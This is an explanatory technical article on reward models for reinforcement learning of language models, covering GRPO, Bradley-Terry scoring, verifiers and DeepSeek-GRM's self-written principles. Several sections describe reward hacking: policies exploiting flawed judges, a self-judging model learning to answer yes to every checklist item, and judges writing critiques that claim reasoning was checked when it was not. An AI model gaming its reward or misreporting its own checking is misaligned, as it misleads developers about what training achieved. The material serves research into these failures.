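# Adaptive training of general-purpose reward models for language models

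## Reward models and reinforcement learning for language models

Reinforcement learning trains a language model, called the policy, by scoring its answers and making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Many tasks in mathematics and code are verifiable, because a program can compare a sum with the correct result or run code against tests. But most requests to a chatbot, such as for a condolence letter or advice about a quarrel with a landlord, have no answer key. To score answers to these general queries, developers train a reward model, which is usually a second language model. The policy shifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

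In the standard method, developers train the reward model once, freeze it, and train the policy against it. An adaptive reward model may write new criteria for each query and reason about the answers before scoring them, and its developers may keep revising it while the policy trains. They hope this will produce a better language model. Showing that it does requires different evidence from showing that the reward model scores higher on tests of judging.

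Lambert (2025) illustrates what this stage of training contributes with an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, a large model that has only been pretrained names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and other scraps of web text. A model that has also gone through the later stages of training names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

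### The training loop

Each training step starts with a batch of queries. The policy writes several answers to each query, sampling with some randomness so that the answers differ, and the reward model scores every finished answer. The training algorithm converts each score into an advantage, a measure of how much better the answer is than the policy's typical answer to the same query. It then adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The updated policy answers the next batch. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a large run that used 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, which gave 512 scores per step.

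Each answer normally gets one score. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes an outcome-level reward as zero at every token (a word or piece of a word) before the last. If a thousand-word answer has one bad paragraph, the score therefore doesn't show where that paragraph is.

Older algorithms estimated "the policy's usual work" with a separate value model, another large network to train alongside the policy. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model and compares each answer with its siblings. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

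$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose four answers receive rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update pushes up every token of the first and last answers and pushes down every token of the middle two. (GRPO also clips the update: once a good answer has become more likely by a set factor than when the policy wrote it, further increases earn nothing.)

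If all four answers receive the same score, every numerator is zero, and so is the standard deviation. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes, so the advantages are zero. The policy learns nothing from that query, whether the answers were all excellent or all dreadful. A judge that gives nearly every answer the same score is therefore useless for training, even if that score is full marks.

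Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in reward, which matters more with a learned judge than with a right-or-wrong check. Rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1, so if the small differences are only noise in the judge's scores, GRPO magnifies the noise. Lambert describes a related bias. Queries on which nearly all answers are right, or nearly all wrong, have a small standard deviation and so yield large advantages. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the one success gets an advantage of about +1.73. A variant known as Dr. GRPO removes the division, but this weakens the signal from hard queries on which only one attempt in many succeeds. That signal may be among the most valuable in the batch, so it isn't obvious which version is better.

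### Turning preferences into scores

People find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to give one essay a precise score, and the classic reward model learns from such comparisons. For the InstructGPT models, presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt at a time. Each ranking was then broken down into pairs.

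The bridge from pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each answer a hidden score $r$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

If one answer scores 2 and another scores 1, the formula gives the first a chance of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 73%, of winning the comparison. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73% because the formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 2 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

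To fit the scores, developers take a language model, replace its final word-predicting layer with a small layer that outputs one number, and run it on both answers in a pair. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the human's choice. In the example above, the loss is about 0.31 if the human picks the higher-scoring answer and about 1.31 if the human picks the other. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. After training on many thousands of pairs, the model can score answers that no human has compared.

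The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the data contain a good deal of genuine disagreement, which a single score per answer has to average over. The labels can also come from a language model. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the order randomised because such judges tend to favour answers in a particular position. The developers kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference in the averaged verdict, and matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset. This is cheaper than hiring contractors, but the reward model also learns DeepSeek-V3's mistaken preferences.

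### Kinds of reward model

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts reward models by what they output and how they score. A scalar reward model outputs only a number. A semi-scalar model outputs a written critique and a number. A generative model outputs only text, and a simple program extracts the score from it (for example, from "Answer 1: 7/10"). Scoring is pointwise when each answer gets its own score, and pairwise when the model picks the better of two answers.

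These choices combine freely, and the combination settles what the reward model can accept as input:

| Output | Scoring | Example | Answers it can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Pointwise | Bradley-Terry reward model | Any number, including one |
| Scalar | Pairwise | PairRM, where the sign of one number names the winner | Two |
| Semi-scalar | Pointwise | CLoud, which writes a critique and then scores | Any number, including one |
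| Semi-scalar | Pairwise | A judge whose probability of naming an answer serves as the score | Two |
| Generative | Pairwise | A chatbot prompted to compare two answers | Two |
| Generative | Pointwise | DeepSeek-GRM, the judge of Liu and colleagues | One, two or many in a single prompt |

The Bradley-Terry model in the table learns from pairs of answers but scores pointwise. After training, it takes a query and one answer and returns a number. A pairwise judge cannot rate a single answer, and it needs an extra procedure to compare more than two. This makes it awkward to use with GRPO, which requires a score for every answer in the group. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers takes 120 judgements per query, while a pointwise judge needs only 16 scores.

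Generative judges are attractive for general queries because they can state their criteria and work through an answer before scoring it. They can also judge the same answer several times and pool the scores, which is of little use with a scalar model that returns the same number every time. However, writing out judgments takes time, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that generative reward models are much slower than scalar models of the same size, and that this limits their use in large reinforcement-learning runs, where the judge must keep up with the policy. Generative judges' scores can also be coarse. DeepSeek-GRM gives whole numbers from 1 to 10 by default, so scoring 16 answers once must produce ties.

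### Reward hacking

Every reward model stands in for something its developers cannot measure directly. Reward hacking means raising the training reward without improving what the developers wanted it to measure. Some definitions, such as the one in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), include only cases in which the true objective gets worse. The broader definition is more useful in practice, because a week of computing time is wasted if the policy only learns to sound confident, even if its answers get no worse.

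Lambert's examples of reward hacking range from verbose, confident answers that score well without helping anyone to repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Lambert also distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure, whereas a reward-hacking policy may score well on new queries too, because the reward model's scores are themselves faulty. Higher reward on held-out queries therefore doesn't rule out hacking.

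The training loop itself is part of the cause. The reward model learned from one collection of answers, and each update makes the policy's answers a little less like that collection. Pan and colleagues describe this as a shift from interpolation to extrapolation, because the reward model must score text increasingly unlike its training data. If it overrates some unfamiliar kind of answer, reinforcement learning will tend to make the policy produce more of it.

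DeepSeek-AI had this problem with its helpfulness model. During training, the reward went up while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, went down. The developers treated this as reward hacking and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage of training. The label is debatable, because the reward wasn't meant to measure programming and a drop on Codeforces doesn't prove that the answers became less helpful.

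*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the cleanest early measurement of overoptimization. Having humans grade a policy throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then trained policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose for a while, peaked, and then fell.

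They fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning with the curve $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and training beyond that point lowers the gold score. Larger proxies and more comparison data both led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. Surprisingly, a larger policy did not exploit its proxy more than a smaller one did, though the comparison covered only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both small today.

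The gold model was itself a reward model with its own errors, so the study shows the scores of two reward models diverging and does not measure human opinion. Later experiments still often use this design, keeping a stronger reference judge out of training to test whether gains in reward are real.

### The KL penalty

The usual defence is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the penalised objective is

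$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the query, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ the weight on the divergence penalty. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the curve of Gao and colleagues. If the reference model opens half its answers with a greeting and the policy now does so 90% of the time, that change alone adds about 0.37 nats of divergence. The penalty is steepest when the policy favours text that the reference model would almost never write. The penalty keeps answers readable and, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) points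 out, close to those the reward model saw in training.

The strength of the KL penalty, set by the coefficient $\beta$, varies widely between projects. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's change but set no firm limit on its total change.

The KL penalty also does not repair a bad reward. When Gao and colleagues varied its size, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a heavier penalty acted like stopping the training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Still, one would expect roughly this effect from a term that contains no information about which answers are good.

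How far a policy can safely move from its starting point depends on how much the reward model has learned. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the true gain from optimising against preference data. This limit grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted divergence. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the limit by only about 40%. Letting $K$ grow faster than $\log M$ risks reward hacking.

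The derivation assumes that someone chooses all the pairs in advance, without any information about which answers are good. Adaptive methods drop this assumption. When a developer collects new comparisons on on-policy outputs, the answers the policy is writing at that point in training, the choice of pairs depends partly on what the policy has learned from earlier rewards. The proved ceiling does not cover that case, so it remains open how much an adaptive reward model could gain.

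## From checking answers to judging them

On verifiable tasks, developers can often do without a reward model and its mistakes. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer or runs the tests, then gives a score of 1 to an answer that passes and 0 to any other. The rest of the training loop stays the same. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to the training recipe for Tülu 3, a family of open language models, and credit DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular.

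RLVR works because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, nobody has to show the policy a correct method if a program can recognise a correct result. The policy might try 16 ways of solving an integral, and training reinforces the ones that reach the right answer. A confident tone doesn't raise the score if the program only compares numbers. Because the program never changes, a rise in scores means that more answers pass the same test. Once developers start revising the scorer, higher scores no longer guarantee this.

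An answer can pass a test and still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests.

### Where rules run out

Rule-based checkers for mathematics tend to have the opposite fault of rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examined three popular ones. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because the answer took an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" where the key had "3 hours". On general science questions, they rejected more than 40% of correct answers. They also wrongly rejected more answers from stronger models, because those models solve harder problems whose answers are harder to match. A fixed checker may therefore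 become less accurate as the policy improves.

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that 60.3% of mathematics exam questions and 45.4% of exam questions drawn from many subjects have a single numerical answer that a rule can verify. Reference answers in its mathematics test sets averaged between 34 and 54 words, depending on the school level, compared with about one word in GSM8K and MATH, two standard benchmarks. Rule-verifiable answers are presumably much rarer for ordinary chatbot requests, which, unlike exam questions, don't usually come with an answer that somebody has already written.

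### Judging against a reference answer

Su and colleagues kept the reference answers but replaced the rule with a generative verifier. This is a language model that reads the question, the last line of the policy's answer and the reference, and decides whether the two answers match. The task is easier than judging an answer unaided: a model needn't know much pharmacology to see that two sentences name the same drug. The reward can be the verdict itself or, for a softer signal, the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes":

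$$r = \pi_\phi(\text{yes} \mid x, a, y_T).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $a$ the reference, $y_T$ the last line of the answer and $\pi_\phi$ the verifier. A doubtful match might get a reward of 0.6, whereas a binary verdict would give it 0 or 1.

To reduce the compute needed to run the verifier during training, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model, mark 160,000 answers that a policy wrote during a reinforcement-learning run. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on those marks and used it to train a policy of the same size. On held-out college-level questions, the untrained policy got 15.0% right. Training with a rule raised this to 24.2%, and training with the small verifier's soft scores raised it to 31.2%. In a separate experiment, increasing the training data from 20,000 to 100,000 examples lowered the rule-trained policy's score from 26.2% to 16.9% but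 raised the verifier-trained policy's score from 30.8% to 35.0%. In the conference version, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) also report that the benefit carried over to seven benchmarks outside the training data.

Su and colleagues also stress that their small policy beat the 72-billion-parameter model, which scored 22.6%. This is weak evidence for the verifier, because plain supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers took the same small policy to 23.1%. The comparison with the rule is more informative, although the rule was crude, passing an answer only if it contained the reference text. The tests were also graded by the verifier's own teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so a policy that had learned to fit the teacher's quirks as a grader would score well too. GPT-4o agreed closely with this grader, which makes it unlikely that the whole gain is an artefact.

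Replacing a rule with a model brings back reward hacking, and a verifier can get better at marking answers while becoming a worse reward. Huang and colleagues first built a hybrid, which used a small language model to check only the answers that the rule had rejected. The policy trained with this hybrid averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 55.0 with the rule alone. They then fine-tuned the small model for verification, and it recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rule had missed, up from 49%. But the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier peaked at 55.6, because the policy had learned to write text that the verifier wrongly accepted.

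Developers therefore have reason to keep using rule-based checks where they are sufficient. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier mattered most on data that was hard to verify. The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that uses exact matching for questions with one correct answer and a judge model for questions that can't be checked this way, such as those about long documents.

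### Making open-ended requests checkable

A condolence letter has no reference answer to compare it with. One way to grade such writing is to break the request into yes-or-no questions. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-R1 to write a checklist for each of about 56,000 prompts before training began. During training, a judge answered every item, and the reward was the fraction of yeses. For example, if a checklist requires three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", an answer that fails only the last check gets a reward of 2/3.

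Averaging several verdicts makes the reward less noisy. If the judge's errors on $K$ items are independent, the variance of the average is at most $1/(4K)$. For eight items that is at most 1/32, compared with up to 1/4 for a single verdict. Errors about the same answer are probably correlated, which shrinks the benefit. Partial credit also rewards the policy for incomplete work.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, training raised the policy's score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, from 73.9% to 85.0%. Training directly on the program's results gave 88.9%. Scores depended a good deal on the checklist used. In shorter runs with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B as judge, checklists written by the untrained policy gave 75.1%, DeepSeek-R1's gave 82.4%, and the true list of constraints gave 85.9%. Splitting the request into a checklist helped mainly when the judge was weak.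 With the 120B judge, a single verdict on the whole answer did slightly better, at 85.6%.

Soft-SVeRL is the variant in which the policy judges its own answers, and it is fragile. Without safeguards, the model learned to answer yes to almost every item, and its IFEval score fell to 55.1% after 400 steps. The model reached a best score of 77.0% when it was also trained on labelled judgements and penalised for yes votes on failed answers.

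A program could have checked every constraint in this experiment, which is why the evaluation is clean. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that subjective tasks may not divide into pass-fail items. For example, a condolence letter can name the deceased, stay under 200 words and avoid every listed cliché, but still be cold.

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR), which turns an open-ended task into a game with a hidden fact set by the game's program. In the paper's implementation, SpyRL, five players, all copies of the model, each write a story from the same prompt, but one of them, the spy, receives a version with 20% of the text masked. The players then read all five stories and vote on who the spy was. A correct vote earns a reward of 1, and the program can check each vote exactly because it assigned the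 spy.

The writers' rewards come from the votes. Let $m_u$ be the number of votes for the spy, $m_j$ the number for another player $j$, and $\bar m_c$ the average among the $n_c$ players who saw the full prompt. Then

$$r_{\text{spy}} = -\beta(m_u - \bar m_c), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{n_c}(m_u - \bar m_c) - \lambda(m_j - \bar m_c),$$

where $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are weights. Suppose both weights are 1, the spy gets three votes and one innocent player gets two. The spy's reward is −2.5, the suspected innocent's is −0.875, and the other three players get 1.125 each. The rewards sum to zero, and even a writer with the full prompt loses by producing a story that looks poorly informed.

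Ten doctoral students ranked anonymised stories for 400 prompts. They ranked the SpyRL-trained model's stories above those of its untrained version 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on another. Although SpyRL uses no outside judge, it nearly matched a policy whose outputs GPT-4o had scored against rubrics during training, winning 48.9% and 48.2% of the time in automated comparisons.

However, the program verifies only who the spy was. Nothing verifies that the least suspected story is the best one, and SpyRL's pseudocode labels the writers' reward "non-verifiable". Over 100 games, GPT-4o ranked stories lower when they attracted more votes, so the votes reflect quality to some extent. They should reflect it best where poor quality looks like missing information. A tactless letter written from a complete prompt may attract few votes because it still looks well informed.

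### Judging without a reference

*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that open-ended requests can have many good answers, and that an answer may satisfy only part of a request. The criteria for a good answer also change from one query to the next. Advice about a landlord should get the law right and suggest a next step, while a condolence letter should be warm.

Whatever the criteria, the judge will make mistakes. Suppose it accepts a bad answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a good one with probability $\rho^-$. If the errors are otherwise random, a good answer's expected reward exceeds a bad answer's by

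$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

A judge that accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones has $J = 0.7$, so the useful signal is 70% as large as a perfect judge's. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment they cite, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and the policy still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards.

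Errors that the policy can trigger at will are far more damaging. When researchers deliberately built one such flaw into a checker, the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. This damage is hard to predict from an error rate measured before training.

A judge that suits the policy's early answers may also fail on later ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without references, caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. That comparison used different models and involved no reinforcement learning. SpyRL tested this more directly. The policy finished at 72.3% on a mathematics benchmark when the voters were frozen, compared with 79.5% when they kept training too.

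| | Fixed checking | Adaptive judging |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | An answer key or a set of tests | Criteria that suit the query |
| Scorer | A program | A language model |
| Typical error | Answer keys reject correct answers in unusual forms; tests pass faulty code | Accepts answers that only look good |
| During policy training | Stays the same | May change |
| What a rising reward can mean | More answers pass the same test | Better answers, a more lenient judge or reward hacking |

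### Four senses of "adaptive"

A reward model can be adaptive in four separate ways, and a system may have one of them without the others.

The criteria for judging an answer can vary with the query. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores answers against a rubric specific to each query. The checklists of Dash and colleagues are also adaptive in this sense, although they stay fixed once training starts.

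A judge model can learn to judge through reinforcement learning. It writes an assessment and earns a reward when its verdict is correct, so it learns ways of reasoning that lead to correct verdicts. DeepSeek-GRM learns to write its own principles this way. Developers can still freeze such a judge before they use it to train a policy.

Some judgements can use more computation than others. The hybrid verifier of Huang and colleagues calls a language model only when its rule-based check rejects an answer. A generative judge could similarly write one assessment of an easy case and several of a hard one.

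Finally, developers can revise the reward model while the policy trains. SpyRL does this by alternating between training the writers and training the voters, and some later systems revise the whole scoring procedure as the policy changes. This sense of "adaptive" is the most directly relevant to reward hacking, since a frozen reward model keeps rewarding a flaw throughout training.

### A checkable target for the judge

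No program can mark a condolence letter, but a program can mark a judge's verdict on two of them if a person has already said which is better. Let $c$ be the judge's choice and $c^\star$ the person's. The judge's reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c = c^\star, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This method applies RLVR to the judge instead of the policy, using preference labels as the correct answers. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, call it the dominant way to train judges. *J1* (2025) used GRPO to train a judge this way on preference pairs from both verifiable and non-verifiable tasks. It also trained a pointwise judge, the kind that suits GRPO, from pairwise labels alone.

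A judge's verdict can be checked exactly against a human label, but the labels are inexact because people often disagree about which answer is better. A judge that guesses between two answers will also be right about half the time. The reward depends only on the final verdict, so a judge that picks the kinder letter because it is longer still gets the full reward. Hong and colleagues argue that this matters most on subjective tasks, where the choice of criterion can decide the verdict. They added the annotators' short written reasons to the training signal, and their judges beat judges trained on verdicts alone by 2 to 9 percentage points in the subjective categories they tested.

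## Training a judge to write its own principles

Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in April 2025, also rewards a judge only for its verdict, but the judge has to state its criteria first. The judge reads a query and the candidate answers, writes principles suited to them, critiques the answers against those principles, and gives each answer a score. The main version of the resulting judge, DeepSeek-GRM, builds on Gemma-2-27B, Google's open 27-billion-parameter model.

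Nobody supplies these principles or marks them. A single model writes the principles $p$ and then the critique $c$:

$$p \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_n), \qquad c \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_n, p).$$

Here $x$ is the query, $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the answers and $\pi_\theta$ is the judge. The critique $c$ contains the scores $S_1,\dots,S_n$. Because the principles $p$ and the critique are part of the same text, training that rewards a correct verdict also makes the principles before it more likely.

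The judge sees the answers before it writes its principles, so it can focus on the issue where they differ, such as whether a tenant had to give notice in writing. It can also choose an answer first and then write principles that favour it. If it chooses the right answer, it receives the same reward either way.

### The pilot experiment

Liu and colleagues first tested whether principles help. They had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers from Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench (a standard test of reward models) in which the worse answer is easy to mistake for the better one. GPT-4o chose correctly 76.1% of the time with no principles and essentially the same, 75.9%, when it wrote its own principles first. When the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts, its accuracy rose to 77.8%.

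This effect is small, because Chat Hard has 456 pairs and the filtered principles gained only about eight correct verdicts. Some principles will also have passed the filter by luck. The filter also requires the correct verdict, which nobody has when a judge scores a policy's new answers. The pilot suggests that GPT-4o can write useful principles, but not reliably. SPCT tries to train a model to write them reliably.

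### Learning from correct judgements

The first stage, rejective fine-tuning, starts from queries whose best answer is already known. Liu and colleagues had a model judge each query's candidate answers several times, and discarded any judgement that failed to give the best answer the highest score. If every judgement for a query was correct, they discarded them all because the query was too easy. They then fine-tuned Gemma on the remaining judgements, mixed with ordinary instruction data.

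This procedure yields nothing from items the model gets wrong every time, which are the items it most needs to learn from. Liu and colleagues therefore added hinted sampling, in which they put the correct choice into the prompt, asked for one judgement, and kept it if its scores agreed with the hint.

Liu and colleagues noticed that when a model was given the better response as a hint, its judgements sometimes skipped the evaluation, especially on reasoning tasks. On a calculus problem, for instance, the critique might call the second derivation sound without checking any of its steps. A judge trained on such critiques may learn to write as if it had checked the reasoning when it has not.

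Hinted judgements still helped. After this stage, the judge averaged 68.8 across four benchmarks, compared with 68.0 without the hinted judgements and 67.4 without the unhinted ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may explain why the unhinted judgements mattered more. They also cite the shortcuts as a reason for adding online reinforcement learning, in which the judge has to find the winner without hints.

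### Rewarding the right winner

In the second stage, GRPO trains the judge itself. If $j^\star$ is the answer with the highest label, the reward for one judgement of two or more answers is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{when } S_{j^\star} > \max_{i \ne j^\star} S_i, \\ -1 & \text{when it is not.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the second of three answers is the best. The judge receives a reward of +1 if it scores them 6, 8 and 7, but −1 if it scores them 6, 8 and 8, because the best answer ties for first place. When the judge sees a single answer, it earns +1 only if its score matches the label exactly, and −1 if it doesn't.

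Scoring a failure as −1 is no harsher than scoring it as 0, because GRPO's normalisation cancels the difference. If three of four judgements are right, each of those gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one gets about −1.73 with either score.

Penalizing ties is useful, because a judge that gives every answer a 7 earns no reward. However, the reward depends only on which answer scores highest. If the second of three answers is the best, the first is dull and the third is dreadful, scores of 1, 8 and 7 put the first and third in the wrong order, yet they earn the same +1 as the more accurate 7, 8 and 1. A policy trained with GRPO learns from every score in its group, including those of the losing answers, which the judge was not rewarded for getting right.

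Liu and colleagues did not separately reward correct formatting. Instead, they used a larger KL penalty to preserve the format and prevent severe biases.

### Adding up several judgements

DeepSeek-GRM samples its text with some randomness, so it may write different principles each time it judges the same answers. Liu and colleagues use this to improve the scores. They sample $k$ judgements, shuffling the order of the answers, and add up the scores for each answer:

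$$S_i^\star = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}.$$

Take an invented case in which a tenant asks how to recover a deposit. Answer A is long and friendly but gives the wrong deadline for a claim. Answer B is curt but correct. Four sampled judgements might look like this:

| Judgement | Main principle | Score for A | Score for B | Estimated chance that the judgement is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal accuracy | 4 | 8 | 0.8 |
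| 2 | Warmth | 8 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | Amount of detail | 9 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Usable next step | 6 | 7 | 0.7 |
| All four added | | 27 | 26 | |
| Only 1 and 4 added | | 10 | 15 | |

Two judgements favour A and two favour B. The sums also take account of the margins, and A wins by a single point.

Adding scores also makes ties rarer, because a single score can take only ten values, while the sum of four can take 37 and the sum of 32 can take 289.

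If the judge's errors were independent, averaging 32 judgements would cut the noise in the score by a factor of $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7. Averaging does not remove an error that the judge repeats every time, such as a bias toward long answers.

### Discarding poor critiques

The last column of the table comes from a second model, which Liu and colleagues call the meta reward model. It is a scalar model that reads the query, the answers and one complete judgement, then estimates whether the judgement is right. Its training label $z$ is 1 if the judgement ranked the best answer first and 0 if it didn't. For an estimate $m$, the training loss is

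$$-\big[z \log m + (1-z)\log(1-m)\big].$$

The meta reward model's training examples include first-stage judgements made without hints and judgements by DeepSeek-GRM, so it learns from the kind of text it will later filter. It then ranks the sampled judgements, and only the higher-ranked half count towards the sums.

In the example, the filter leaves judgements 1 and 4, and B wins 15 to 10. Without the filter, A leads by one point. If A and B were the whole group in a GRPO step, that lead would push the policy towards A as hard as a large lead would. With the filter, the step would push the policy towards B instead.

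The label $z$ depends only on the verdict, so a careless critique that names the right winner counts as a good example. A policy trained against the filtered scores could learn to exploit both the filter and the judge, and a test on fixed answers wouldn't reveal this.

### Results on tests of judging

Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-GRM on four sets of answers with known preferences. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has one part based on people's votes between chatbot answers and another, PPE Correctness, that pairs right with wrong answers to verifiable questions. RMB tests judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, sometimes with more than two answers. The scores are percentages:

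| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise generative judge on the same base | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| Scalar model on the same base | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes with filtering | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
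| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |

The pairwise judge in the top row, which Liu and colleagues label "LLM-as-a-Judge", had the same training as DeepSeek-GRM, except that its reinforcement-learning stage used only pairs. The 2.1-point gap between them is therefore a rough measure of what principles and pointwise scoring add to otherwise similar training. Because both models were trained, the gap is a poor measure of how much the training as a whole achieved.

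With a single judgement, DeepSeek-GRM scores higher than the scalar model by 11.1 points on RMB and 4.3 on RewardBench, but lower by 3.6 on PPE Preference and 6.9 on PPE Correctness. Its average is only 1.3 points higher, and a different mix of tests could have put the scalar model ahead.

The 32 votes add 1.1 points, and the filter adds another 1.8. If random variation between judgements caused most of the errors, voting should help more than this, so DeepSeek-GRM probably repeats many of its errors from sample to sample. Unlike voting, the filter uses a scalar model trained on correct labels. Its largest gain, 2.8 points, is on PPE Correctness, where the ordinary scalar model was already strong. With 32 votes but no filter, DeepSeek-GRM is still slightly behind GPT-4o, although GPT-4o does better mainly on RMB and on people's votes.

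### Which parts of the method mattered

Removing the principles lowered the single-judgement average from 69.9 to 67.5. This drop is the best evidence that principles help, and it is larger than any effect in the pilot.

Online reinforcement learning helped even without the first stage. It raised the average score of a model with only general instruction training from 66.1 to 68.7, almost the same as the 68.8 from rejective fine-tuning alone. Doing both gave 69.9, so the model seems to learn much the same thing from each stage, with some benefit from combining them.

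The average fell most, from 68.8 to 63.3, when Liu and colleagues left the general instruction data out of the first stage. This is presumably because a judge of general queries has to understand many kinds of request, and training only on judgements does not maintain that ability well.

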